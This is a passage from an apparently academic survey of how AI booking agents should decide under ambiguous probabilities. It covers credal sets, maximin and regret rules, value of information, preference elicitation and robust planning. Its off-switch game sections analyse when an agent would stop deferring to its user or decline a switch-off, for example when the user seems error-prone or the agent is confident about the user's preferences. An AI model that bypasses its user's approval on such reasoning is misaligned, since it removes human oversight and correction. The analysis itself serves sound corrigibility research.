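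The problem can arise without dilation. Suppose a fair coin will decide what the user gets. On tails the user gets the strike voucher, and on heads the user gets either the train ticket or Flexible, whichever the agent picks. If the agent picks before the toss, it picks Flexible, because a half-and-half mixture of Flexible and the voucher has a lower expectation of 45.25, against 37.5 for the same mixture of the train and the voucher. If it sees the coin land heads first, it compares only the two tickets and picks the train, which has a lower expectation of 65, against 62.5 for Flexible. Before the toss, the agent values picking the train on heads at 37.5, so it would give up as much as 7.75 points to avoid seeing the coin before it picks, even though the coin is unrelated to strikes. Bradley and Steele adapt a general version of this argument from Seidenfeld. It applies to rules that rank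 every option but violate independence, so Hurwicz's rule and the smooth ambiguity rule have the same problem.

Their own solution is to give up the complete ranking. They prove that under maximality, an agent may always accept free information. In the coin example, under the distribution that makes $X$ certain, the best plan is to accept the bet after "$X$" and refuse it after "not $X$", which is worth 0.3 on average. Maximality allows the agent to accept or refuse after either message, so it might follow this plan or one worth 0.1, 0 or −0.2. Avoiding the message is worth 0.1, which is better than some of these plans but worse than the best one, so it does not clearly beat learning. By Good's theorem, the same is true for every distribution in the set. The result also holds for E-admissibility.

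Both rules solve the problem only partly, because they also allow the agent to pay to avoid the message. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets does better. A designer could make the agent accept free information whenever its rule permits, but the agent must still choose after the message. If it breaks ties by the highest lower expectation, it will refuse the bet both times and gain nothing from the information.

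### Letting the user decide

Deferring avoids this problem because the agent has no later choice to make. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed deferring in order to find out when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth $u$ to the human, and being switched off is worth 0. It tries to maximise the human's utility but does not know $u$. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. A human who knows $u$ lets the robot go ahead if $u$ is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth the larger of $u$ and 0, and

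$$E[\max(u,0)]\ \ge\ \max(E[u],\,0).$$

Deferring to the user is strictly better than acting at once if the agent thinks that $u$, the action's value to the user, could be either positive or negative. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with Stuart Russell's example of an agent that might book an expensive hotel. The agent considers every value of $u$ from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If it defers, the user accepts with probability 0.6, and accepted bookings are worth 30 on average, so deferring has an expected value of 18. The difference of 8 arises because the user rejects bookings with negative value.

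Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the advantage depends on the human's decision being connected to $u$. A robot gains nothing if someone presses the switch at random, or if the robot already knows $u$. They conclude that designers should make machines suitably uncertain about what people want.

The argument also holds under maximin if the user knows $u$. Deferring then yields the larger of $u$ and 0, which is never worse than booking or doing nothing. Its expected utility is therefore at least as high as that of either alternative under every distribution in the credal set, so its lower expectation is at least as high too. Suppose the hotel is worth 60 to a user who likes it and −40 to one who doesn't, and the agent knows only that the chance of liking it is between 0.5 and 0.9. The lower expectation is 10 for booking at once and 30 for deferring. The same reasoning works for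 Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret and the smooth ambiguity rule, because none of them ranks an option below one that is no better in any state.

The argument can fail if the agent has to interpret the user's answer and act on it. Suppose the agent knows from good records that the chance the user will like the hotel is 0.7, so booking is worth 30. It asks for the user's opinion, and the user replies, "Whatever you prefer." The agent doesn't know whether people who say this tend to like such hotels, and it would know as little about any other reply. As with the anonymous post about the strike, its interval for that chance widens to the whole range from 0 to 1. The lower expectation of booking falls to −40, so a maximin agent books nothing, and asking has reduced the value from 30 to 0. If the agent had instead shown the user the hotel with buttons to accept or reject it, deferring would have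 been worth 42. A cautious agent should therefore ask for a decision when it can't tell what a comment would mean.

### Users who make mistakes

The user may also decide badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. In their model of a human who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake, the robot stops deferring once it is confident enough about $u$ and the human is unreliable enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

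Neth shows how low the error rate can be. Suppose the assistant considers every value of $u$ from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to a user who never errs is worth 40.5. Now suppose that with probability $\epsilon$ the answer is the opposite of what the user wants, perhaps because the assistant misheard or because the user was not being honest. Deferring is then worth

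$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\epsilon\times 5=40.5-41\epsilon,$$

which is less than 40 if the error rate is above about 1.2 per cent.

This agent satisfies every condition of Good's theorem, so it still expects to lose nothing by hearing the user's answer, only by having to follow it. At an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth about 39.7, while hearing the answer and then deciding is worth 40, because the agent would book the hotel whatever the user said.

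Under maximin, doubt about what the user wants can make deferring more attractive, while doubt about whether the user will answer correctly can make it less so. Suppose the user's error rate could be as high as 5 per cent. If the agent knows that the chance of the user wanting the hotel is 0.9, the lower expectation of deferring is 38.45, less than that of booking, so the agent books at once. If it knows only that this chance is between 0.6 and 0.9, the lower expectation is 25 for booking and 25.55 for deferring, so it defers.

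Neth also argues that some agents might not defer because they do not value learning. These include agents that have imprecise probabilities, are averse to ambiguity, or follow risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that can give extra weight to bad outcomes. Even an agent that maximises expected utility may refuse information if it is not certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth considers such doubts realistic because exact updating is computationally intractable, so real programs can at best approximate it.

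This argument applies less widely to agents with credal sets than it seems to. Maximin can require an agent to avoid free information, but maximality and E-admissibility only permit it. In the original game, even a maximin agent has no reason to avoid the user's answer. "Yes" means that $u$ is at least 0 and "no" means that it is below 0, so after either answer the same action is best under every distribution in the set. The agent has a reason to avoid an answer only if it is unsure what the answer means. Neth acknowledges in a note that it also matters whether the user's answer takes effect automatically or the agent decides afterwards.

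The argument from mistakes is stronger. Neth defends it against the objection that an agent is right not to defer to someone who is probably mistaken. The off-switch game, Neth answers, was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the agent's values and starting beliefs correctly. But if users can err, the starting beliefs determine whether the agent defers, and an agent that is wrongly confident that its user loves expensive hotels will book one without asking. Designers can prevent this for purchases by requiring the user's approval whatever the agent calculates, as ChatGPT Wallet does. Neth's point matters more when users approve purchases in advance and the agent decides when to check with them.

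### Choosing questions when the user's utilities are unknown

The booking agent knows exactly how its user scores each ticket, but a real agent would have to learn this. Until it does, it can keep a set $U$ of utility functions that fit what the user has told it, alongside its credal set $C$. The worst regret of option $f$ is then

$$\max_{u\in U}\ \max_{p\in C}\Big(\max_g EU_{p,u}(g)-EU_{p,u}(f)\Big).$$

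Every function in $U$ must use the same 0-to-100 scale, or the agent could not compare regrets across them.

Suppose the agent knows the user's scores for the air fares but not how much a slow journey would bother them, so the train's score could be anywhere from 50 to 90. The flexible fare has the smallest worst-case regret, at 27.5, which occurs when the chance of a strike is 0.5 and the train's score is 90.

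Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, use such worst cases to choose questions, in problems where only the utilities are unknown. Their method finds the option with the smallest worst regret and the rival that causes this regret, then asks about the number that offers the largest potential reduction. One type of question splits that number's range in half. For the booking agent, the number is the train's score and the midpoint is 70. The agent would therefore ask whether the user prefers the train to a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. The answer changes the worst regrets as follows:

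| Ticket | Before asking | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Saver | 35.5 | 35.5 | 15.5 |
| Flexible | 27.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Train | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The agent buys the train ticket if the user answers "yes" and Flexible if the user answers "no". A user who scores the train at 65, as in the original example, would answer "no".

Maximin gives the agent less reason to ask. The highest lower expectation is 62.5, from Flexible, and it is still 62.5 if the user says no. An agent that considers only this guarantee would not ask if asking had any drawback. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), which used randomly generated data, choosing questions by regret led to lower worst-case regret, and choosing them by maximin led to higher worst-case utility.

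Braziunas and Boutilier tested their method on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion combinations. Most of their strategies cut worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Simple comparisons between partial descriptions of a car worked well for the first ten or so questions. But the users were simulated, and real people would find some of the questions about gambles hard to answer. Regan (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applies the same idea to plans with many steps and finds near-optimal plans without asking the user to specify every reward.

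Learning a person's preferences can still take many questions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) needed roughly 40 comparisons per participant to learn how people weigh the goals of a transplant policy. They prove that the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to the number of goals, even if the person's utility is a simple weighted sum. Without such a restriction, it can grow exponentially. Forty questions are reasonable for a policy on donor hearts but far too many for one plane ticket. However, a booking agent can reuse the answers on later trips, so the burden per purchase may be small.

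### Users who cannot compare two options

These methods usually assume that the user can say which of two options is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examine what happens when the user can't. In their version of the off-switch game, the user first sends the agent a set of choices, from which the agent estimates the user's utilities. In their running example, an employee of an online shop handles a complaint about a defective product and can refund the customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back to assess it. Each outcome affects the shop's cash and either meets the conditions of its returns policy or doesn't.

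Suppose one response is 4 points better for cash and 4 points worse for policy than another. An employee who cares about both goals may be unable to rank the responses. If the shop's software requires an answer, the employee has to weigh cash against policy, and the weight may vary from one day to the next. The employee chooses the first response when cash gets more than half the weight, and the second otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues prove that these reversals look like random mistakes to an agent that assumes a single utility function, although the employee is fully rational. The apparent error rate is highest where the two goals conflict.

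An agent that is certain of the user's utilities will never defer to a user who seems to make mistakes. In 1,000 simulations with noisy preferences, a program that estimated one utility function without any measure of uncertainty never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting users say that they cannot compare two options, and having the agent learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that, for such an agent, neither acting at once nor doing nothing beats deferring to a rational user.

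This is weaker than proving that deferring is best, because the agent may be unable to compare deferring with the alternatives. The damage from forced choices also depends on how certain the agent is of the user's utilities, since an unsure agent may defer even to someone who seems erratic. Offering a "can't say" button is still good advice, because it has little downside and prevents the agent from mistaking a hard choice for a careless one.

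### How often to ask

If the credal set leaves a decision open, the agent can let the user choose, so the designer doesn't have to add an arbitrary tie-breaker. But an agent that asked whenever more than one option was maximal would ask about almost every purchase, and the user might start approving its requests without reading them.

The agent can compare what it expects to gain from deferring with the burden of interrupting the user. For the hotel whose value lies between −40 and 60, deferring gains 8 points, so it is worthwhile if the burden is smaller than that. For the hotel between −10 and 90, deferring gains only half a point, even if the user never errs. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent that is certain of the user's utilities never defers if messages are penalised. They conclude that people who value their supervision should not penalise messages. This advice is hard for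 a busy user to follow, because interruptions are a burden whether or not the agent counts them. They also note that companies that charge by use profit from frequent exchanges, so a provider may have a reason to make its agent ask too much.

An agent that asks its user many questions at first may not have to keep doing so. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised learning agent that applies maximin to a set of models of the world and can hand any decision to a mentor. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. Something similar might hold for a booking agent if its user's tastes and the travel market stayed fairly stable.

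The agent can also use worst regret to decide when to stop asking. Suppose answering a question is as bad for the user as losing 3 points. The question about the train lowers the worst regret from 27.5 to at most 20, so it is worth asking. If the user says yes, the agent could next ask whether the train's score is above 80. That would lower the worst regret to 10 or 17.5, a guaranteed improvement of only 2.5 points, so the agent stops asking and buys the train ticket.

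If the user says no to the first question, the worst regret is 9.5, and further questions about the train could lower it by at most 1.5 points. The rest comes from the unknown chance of a strike, and the user probably knows no more about that than the agent does. The agent could still ask the user to pick a ticket, but the user would mainly be deciding how cautious to be.

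## Whose caution should the agent apply?

People who book their own travel use their own information and their own caution, and they never have to separate the two. When an agent books for someone else, its credal set depends on someone's evidence and its decision rule reflects someone's attitude to ambiguity, but the evidence and the attitude need not come from the same person.

The agent's set of probabilities should usually reflect the agent's evidence rather than the user's. If a user has no idea how likely a strike is, a set that represents the user's beliefs runs from 0 to 1. A maximin agent with a set that wide may buy nothing, even though the forecasts it has read rule out the extremes. People use agents partly because agents can find out things their users don't know. When the user knows something relevant that the agent doesn't, the agent should revise its set. For example, a user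 whose sister works for the airline may know that the union has already settled.

Better information doesn't determine how cautious the agent should be, however. The agent may know more about strikes than its user does, but the user bears the consequences of the choice of ticket.

### Standing in for one user or for all of them

Nobody can sensibly hold a booking program morally responsible for its choices. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma therefore treats such programs as *moral proxies*, extensions of the agency of the people they act for. The *moral proxy problem* is to decide who those people are. A program could stand in for the individual user, who would otherwise have made the choice, or for a designer or regulator, who can control how thousands of copies choose.

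Thoma's main example is a program that coordinates rescues. It can send a team to one accident, where the team is certain to save one person, or to another, where the team has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. All lives count equally, and nothing else distinguishes the options. A program that maximises the expected number of lives saved sends the team to the second, because 1.5 is more than 1. Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone who disagrees, Thoma lowers the chance of saving three to 34 per cent. The expected number is still higher at the second accident, at 1.02, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain.

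A human coordinator might face such a choice once in a career, but a designer makes it for every case at once. Suppose there are 100 cases with the original odds and independent outcomes, and the program must choose the same way each time. Always taking the sure option saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. The caution that seemed reasonable in one case now seems excessive.

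Thoma gets the same result for a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two. Many people would stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200.

So a proxy for the individual should be able to avoid risk, while a proxy for the designer should be risk-neutral. Designers who build programs to maximise an expected score have in effect adopted the designer's viewpoint, often without noticing that they had a choice.

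Thoma finds serious problems with both options. If designers copy the caution of individuals, they knowingly release programs that will almost certainly save fewer people. If they don't, they impose one answer to a question on which reasonable people disagree and that no company or government used to control. They also can't tell users that everyone gains from the common rule, as everyone might from a rule against selfish driving, because a cautious user's own odds don't improve when other people's programs take risks too. Sharing responsibility between designers and users doesn't remove the conflict, since it seems unfair to blame users for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases.

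Some of this reasoning needs adjusting for the booking agent. The user's scores for the tickets already include any dislike of gambling, so a designer who wanted neutrality about risk would have to change the scores. The decision rule concerns only ambiguity. Thoma's argument is harder to apply there, because it assumes that the program knows the probabilities and that the cases are independent.

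### What pooling does to ambiguity

Suppose a platform runs agents for two users, and nobody knows the bias of a certain coin. One user is offered the first of Elga's bets, which loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. The other is offered the second, which wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet has a lower expectation of −10, so each maximin agent refuses. If both had accepted, the two users together would have gained 5 however the coin landed. The agents can't avoid this by planning ahead, because neither knows about the other user's offer.

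Accepting both bets produces a gain for the pair, but one user still loses 10. The platform could prevent this by pooling the results and paying each user 2.5. Each would then do better than by refusing, whatever the coin's bias. Cautious users would welcome this arrangement, so the platform can adopt it without first solving the moral proxy problem. It works only with money or something else that the platform can move between users, which rules out benefits such as arriving on time.

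Pooling achieves much less when everyone is exposed to the same event in the same way. Suppose a thousand users want to travel on the day of the possible strike, they all score the tickets as in the booking example, and the platform can add up their scores. A thousand Flexible tickets have a lower expectation of 62,500, and a thousand train tickets have one of 65,000. Both are a thousand times the figure for one user, so the train is still the maximin choice.

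Now suppose the thousand users travel on different days. Strikes on those days are independent and all have the same chance, but the platform knows only that this chance is between 0.1 and 0.5. Good and bad luck on individual days now averages out, as it does in Thoma's examples:

| Chance of a strike each day | Average score with Flexible | Chance that Flexible beats the train in total |
|---|---|---|
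| 0.1 | 80.5 | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 71.5 | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 67 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 0.02% |

The platform has removed nearly all the risk but none of the ambiguity. Thoma's case for neutrality depends on being almost certain which policy gives the better total, and here the platform can be that certain only if it already knows the chance of a strike. Looking at the total therefore gives a designer no reason to replace the set with its midpoint. Thoma notes that people who face a risky choice many times may also have reason to be neutral about it, but repetition does not give someone who travels often that reason if the same unknown chance applies to every trip.

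The platform does gain evidence by seeing what happens on all those days. Its records will gradually narrow the set of probabilities, perhaps until even a maximin agent would buy Flexible. This is a good reason for agents to use the platform's evidence, but it has no bearing on whose caution they should apply.

Pooling can also create ambiguity that no single user faces. Suppose two users fly with different airlines, and the chance of a strike is known from good records to be 0.3 for each, but nobody knows whether the strikes are connected. Each user faces only a known risk, but for a company that has promised to compensate both, the chance of paying twice could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The planner in the earthquake example faces the same problem, and Blanchet and colleagues prove that spreading protection more evenly makes the total loss more ambiguous. An agent that adopted the company's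 caution might therefore avoid tickets that were good for its user.

### Copying the user or offering a few settings

If the agent should apply the user's caution, the designer still has to decide how closely the agent should follow it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two models. In the *proxy* model, the agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk as exactly as it can. In the *off-the-shelf* model, the agent is a tool, and the developer offers a short menu of tested risk settings.

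The choice depends partly on why attitudes to risk matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if they were cautious only to make sure they ended up with enough money, but they have lost something of value if they also cared about not running such risks. The proxy model suits people who care about the risks taken for them as well as the results.

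The menu is modelled on the choice of retirement funds. In an illustration from the broker Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1 per cent a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent. A moderate portfolio would have returned 9.4 per cent, with a maximum loss of 32.3 per cent, and an aggressive one 10 per cent, with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent. Savers can compare these figures without understanding how the funds work. The experts who choose which portfolios to offer leave out extreme ones.

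Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the menu, in part because people's attitudes to risk are hard to measure. Economists often ask people to choose between hypothetical lotteries, but the results vary with the stakes, the wording and the method. Even the ranking of people from most to least cautious can change. People are also more cautious with real money than they expect to be.

Actual behaviour is a better guide, and so is asking people directly. The economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed 22,000 Germans and found that people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks predicted their choices in experiments with real payoffs. A single common factor explained about 60 per cent of the variation in attitudes across areas such as driving, health and money. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest asking users for a rating from 0 to 10, matching them to a broad profile, and then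 adjusting the profile for each kind of decision. In their illustration, a user who answers 0 or 1 gets to the airport six hours before an international flight, and one who answers 9 or 10 gets there one hour before.

They set ambiguity aside, and only some of their advice carries over to it, including the idea of offering a menu. The booking agent's developer could offer a maximin setting, described as the one with the highest guaranteed average, and a minimax regret setting, described as the one that stays closest to the best ticket whichever forecast is right. The agent would buy the train ticket under the first setting and Flexible under the second.

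The survey question is unsuitable for setting an agent's caution about ambiguity, because willingness to take risks is different from willingness to act on unknown odds. An agent that used it this way would also count the user's dislike of gambling twice, since the scores already include it. A bad result is also harder to explain with a set of probabilities. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent could tell the user that the outcome had a 20 per cent chance and ask whether to keep making such decisions. The booking agent could say only that the chance was between 10 and 50 per cent.

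Many users will never open the settings, so the default will often determine which ticket the agent buys. For people whose attitude is unknown, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a car-pool driver discovers that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver may have them repaired and arrive late without asking the passengers, but needs their permission to drive them without seat belts. If maximin counts as a reasonable attitude, an agent that follows this principle will book the train.

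Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle treats exposure to a loss as more serious than the loss of a chance at something better, which already assumes considerable caution. The objection is stronger for tickets than for seat belts. The train is 15.5 points worse for the user than Flexible if the chance of a strike is 0.1, and only 2.5 points better if it is 0.5. Developers may have their own reason to like a cautious default, since a user stranded by a strike will probably complain, while one who took a slow train on a day when the planes flew is less likely to blame the agent.

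### How people respond to ambiguity

Designing an agent that copies its user, or choosing a default that suits most users, requires some idea of how people feel about ambiguity. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analyse an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. Each asset paid out in a different one of three states. One state had a known chance of 1/3. The other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, so a subject could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two assets that depended on them. In a comparison experiment, 168 people made the same kind of choices knowing that each state had a chance of 1/3.

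For each subject, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much the budgets would have to shrink before the choices fitted a given theory. A score of 1 is a perfect fit. The choices fitted expected utility about as well when some probabilities were unknown as when all were known. But only 28.6 per cent of subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility, while 68.2 per cent did so for a broad class of theories that allow for attitudes to ambiguity. A broader class always fits at least as well, so the researchers simulated people who treated the three states alike but made random errors. Moving to the broader class improved the fit more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones, which suggests that many real subjects responded to the ambiguity.

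Their response was usually mild. Dembo and colleagues tested a version of Hurwicz's rule that allowed for every possible division of the unknown 2/3. In this experiment, a weight of 0.5 on the worst case gives the same choices as expected utility with equal probabilities. The best-fitting weight was typically just above 0.5, and below 0.65 for nearly everyone. Maximin over the whole range was among the worst fits. The booking agent, with its own credal set, buys Flexible at any weight from about 0.43 to 0.86, so if it copied the weight of almost any of these people, it would buy the same ticket as the single-probability agent that settled on 0.3.

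That conclusion assumes that the subjects took the whole range of probabilities seriously. As Dembo and colleagues point out, an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether someone gives the worst case a moderate weight over a wide range or full weight over a narrow one. An agent that learns by watching its user has the same problem. Suppose the user has always bought tickets as if the chance of a strike were 0.4, and valued strike vouchers as if it were 0.2. This behaviour fits maximin with a set from 0.2 to 0.4, but it fits Hurwicz's rule equally well, with a weight of 0.75 and a set from 0.1 to 0.5. If the agent copies the maximin rule and applies it to its own forecasts, it buys the train ticket. If it copies the weight of 0.75, it buys Flexible. To find out which is right, it would have to ask what the user believed about strikes at the time.

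Other experiments suggest that strong aversion to ambiguity is less common than Ellsberg's examples might lead one to expect. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested students in a laboratory and a general sample of Americans, and found that maximin explained nothing that expected utility did not. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, when subjects could choose which events to bet on, a large majority were neutral to ambiguity and few were averse. Letting subjects choose makes a bet harder to rig, so the result fits Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that much of the usual caution is suspicion. But some experiments may understate the aversion, because researchers often pay subjects for one decision picked at random, which lets subjects hedge across decisions. Dembo and colleagues cite a finding that this practice roughly halves the measured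 aversion in experiments like Ellsberg's, though they think it matters much less in their own.

People seem to treat ambiguity much the same way when deciding for someone else as when deciding for themselves. According to Virginia Tech's *ppe research group explores other regarding preferences under ambiguity* (2020), participants in a 287-person experiment tended to avoid ambiguity both for themselves and for one other person. *Ambiguity attitudes in the loss domain* (2018) likewise reports no systematic difference between choices for oneself and for others when the choices concerned losses. In *Collective choices under ambiguity*, Levati, Napel and Soraperra (2017) had people choose, alone or in groups of three, between an urn with a 45 per cent chance of a prize and one with an unknown chance. Most participants were consistent across their decisions, although being responsible for others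 had some effect.

These results describe what human delegates do, not necessarily what they should do. They are also little help to a designer, because any attitude a program applies is one that somebody has given it.

### Attitudes a user might disown

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish what people say they prefer, what their behaviour suggests they prefer, and what would best serve their deeper values. An agent that copies its user's behaviour may preserve a habit the user would give up after thinking about it, as some of the people Ellsberg questioned did.

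The agent can often make progress by asking why the user is cautious. One user may avoid Flexible because they suspect the airline will find an excuse not to pay the refund. That is a belief about the ticket, so the agent can check the terms and correct the scores if necessary. Another user may have learned from buying used cars that unknown odds usually favour the seller. The agent can explain that the choice of ticket has no effect on the strike. If the user understands all this and still prefers a ticket whose value doesn't depend on an unknown chance, the agent has no good reason to overrule that preference.

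Overruling the user's own attitude to risk is easier to defend when a choice endangers other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues would not let a self-driving car copy a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit. If an agent is too cautious when it chooses a ticket, that mostly affects the person who travels on it.

Being cautious in each separate choice can also leave users worse off by their own cautious standards. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe investors who choose the safest option every time and end up with much less for retirement, which may be what they feared. Similarly, the maximin agent that buys the train ticket and then refuses the strike voucher misses the better guarantee its user would have had from Basic and the voucher. Someone who saw the two decisions together would probably not defend the result. In that case, the agent serves the user better by applying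 their caution to the combined result than by copying it purchase by purchase.

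## How are such agents computed, and how have they performed?

The four-ticket example is small enough to work out by hand. An agent that combines several purchases or plans several steps ahead has many more states to consider, and its computing time depends on how its designer describes the credal set. Researchers have built a few agents that use credal sets and compared them with single-probability agents, mostly in small simulations.

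### Finding the worst distribution

With two states, the booking agent needs only two calculations per ticket, one at each end of its range. With more states, designers usually describe the credal set by linear constraints, such as lower and upper limits on the probabilities of events. The set is then a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. An option's expected utility is a weighted sum of the state probabilities, so it takes its lowest value at a corner. The agent can check every corner, or it can solve

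$$\min_{p}\ \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))\quad\text{subject to the constraints on } p.$$

This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software can solve quickly without listing the corners.

If the only constraints are a lower and an upper limit on each state's probability, the agent can find the lower expectation with a shortcut that Löhr and colleagues use. It starts each state at its lower limit and gives the remaining probability to the worst states first, each up to its upper limit. Suppose the booking agent distinguishes a partial strike from a full one. It gives "no strike" a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and each kind of strike a probability from 0.05 to 0.3. Flexible is worth 85 without a strike, 60 in a partial strike and 40 in a full one. The lower limits add up to 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, the full strike gets 0.25, which brings it to its upper limit, and the partial strike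 gets 0.15. Flexible's lower expectation is therefore 0.5 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 66.5.

Checking corners becomes impractical when there are many separate unknowns. Twenty unrelated events, each with its own interval, have more than a million combinations of end points. A short list of corners, however, is a convenient way to store the agent's beliefs. Aryal and colleagues store only the corners in their infra-Bayesian agent, and their update never creates new ones, so the list does not grow as the agent learns.

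Large problems usually need a more compact description. A Bayesian network replaces one large distribution with a small table for each variable, which gives its probabilities for every combination of the variables that directly influence it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a *credal network* allows the probabilities in these tables to be imprecise. Such a network is easy to store, but finding the exact limits on a probability is hard because the worst value for an entry in one table can depend on the values in the others, so the agent cannot treat the tables one at a time. The problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every network. It is NP-hard even for some tree-shaped networks whose single-probability versions are easy to query.

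A designer can use approximate limits, but if the approximate lower expectation is too high, the user loses the guarantee that justified maximin. An approximation that is too low keeps the guarantee but makes the agent more cautious than its beliefs require.

### Planning backwards

For plans with many steps, the standard model is a *Markov decision process*. The agent is in some situation, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation with a probability that depends only on the old situation and the action. (The field calls these situations "states", but they are stages in a plan, whereas a state in the booking example is a way the world could turn out.) In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for a *robust* version, in which the agent has a set of probabilities for each move. If $C(x,a)$ is the set for action $a$ in situation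 $x$, the value of being in $x$ is

$$V(x)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in C(x,a)}\ \sum_{x'}p(x')\,\big[r(x,a,x')+V(x')\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for the move and $V(x')$ is the value of the next situation. This is the usual Bellman equation with an added minimum. The agent solves it backwards from the end of the plan.

Consider the agent that can wait to hear whether pay talks have broken down. Its best plan after waiting guarantees 82.5 on average. Now suppose that the tickets may sell out in the meantime. The chance that they are still on sale is between 0.6 and 0.9, and if they are gone, the user stays at home, which scores 45. Buying now guarantees 65, from the train. One step of the equation gives

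$$\max\Big\{65,\ \min_{0.6\le q\le 0.9}\big[82.5\,q+45\,(1-q)\big]\Big\}=\max\{65,\ 67.5\}=67.5,$$

so the agent waits. It did not need to look again at the probabilities behind the 82.5, which is why the method can handle long plans. Each step costs only one extra minimisation per action.

The shortcut requires the uncertainty at each step to be independent of the uncertainty at the other steps, a condition called rectangularity. Suppose instead that tickets sell fastest when the talks are going well, so that the chance they are still on sale rises steadily from 0.6 when the chance of a breakdown is 0.2 to 0.9 when it is 0.5. Waiting is then worth at least 73.8, because the two worst cases cannot occur together. The Bellman equation still gives a valid lower bound, but it is lower than necessary. Finding the best plan when the unknowns can depend on one another in any way is again NP-hard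 in general.

### A slot machine with a trap

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In some worlds the better arm has a trap that occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but none to whether there is a trap, so it judges each arm by the worse of the two cases. The Bayesian agent assigns the trap a prior probability and always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret here is the expected shortfall over a whole run.

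| Worlds with a trap | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The large difference in the third row depends on an extreme prior, under which the agent's odds on a trap are wrong by a factor of nearly 10,000. A prior nowhere near correct could still have prevented the problem. The regret figures fit a run of 100 pulls with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If the agent gives the trap a probability $t$, the better arm is then worth about $0.7-10t$ and the other arm 0.3. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid that arm whenever it thought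 a trap more than 4 per cent likely, so equal weights for the two kinds of world would have been enough.

When traps are rare, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution adds a lot of regret, because it spends almost the entire run on the worse arm and loses 0.4 per pull. The Bayesian agent occasionally meets a catastrophe, but even counting about 610 points of regret for each world with a trap adds only about 6 points to its average. The trial therefore shows that maximin protects against a badly wrong prior, but the overall loss from using it depends on how rare the danger is.

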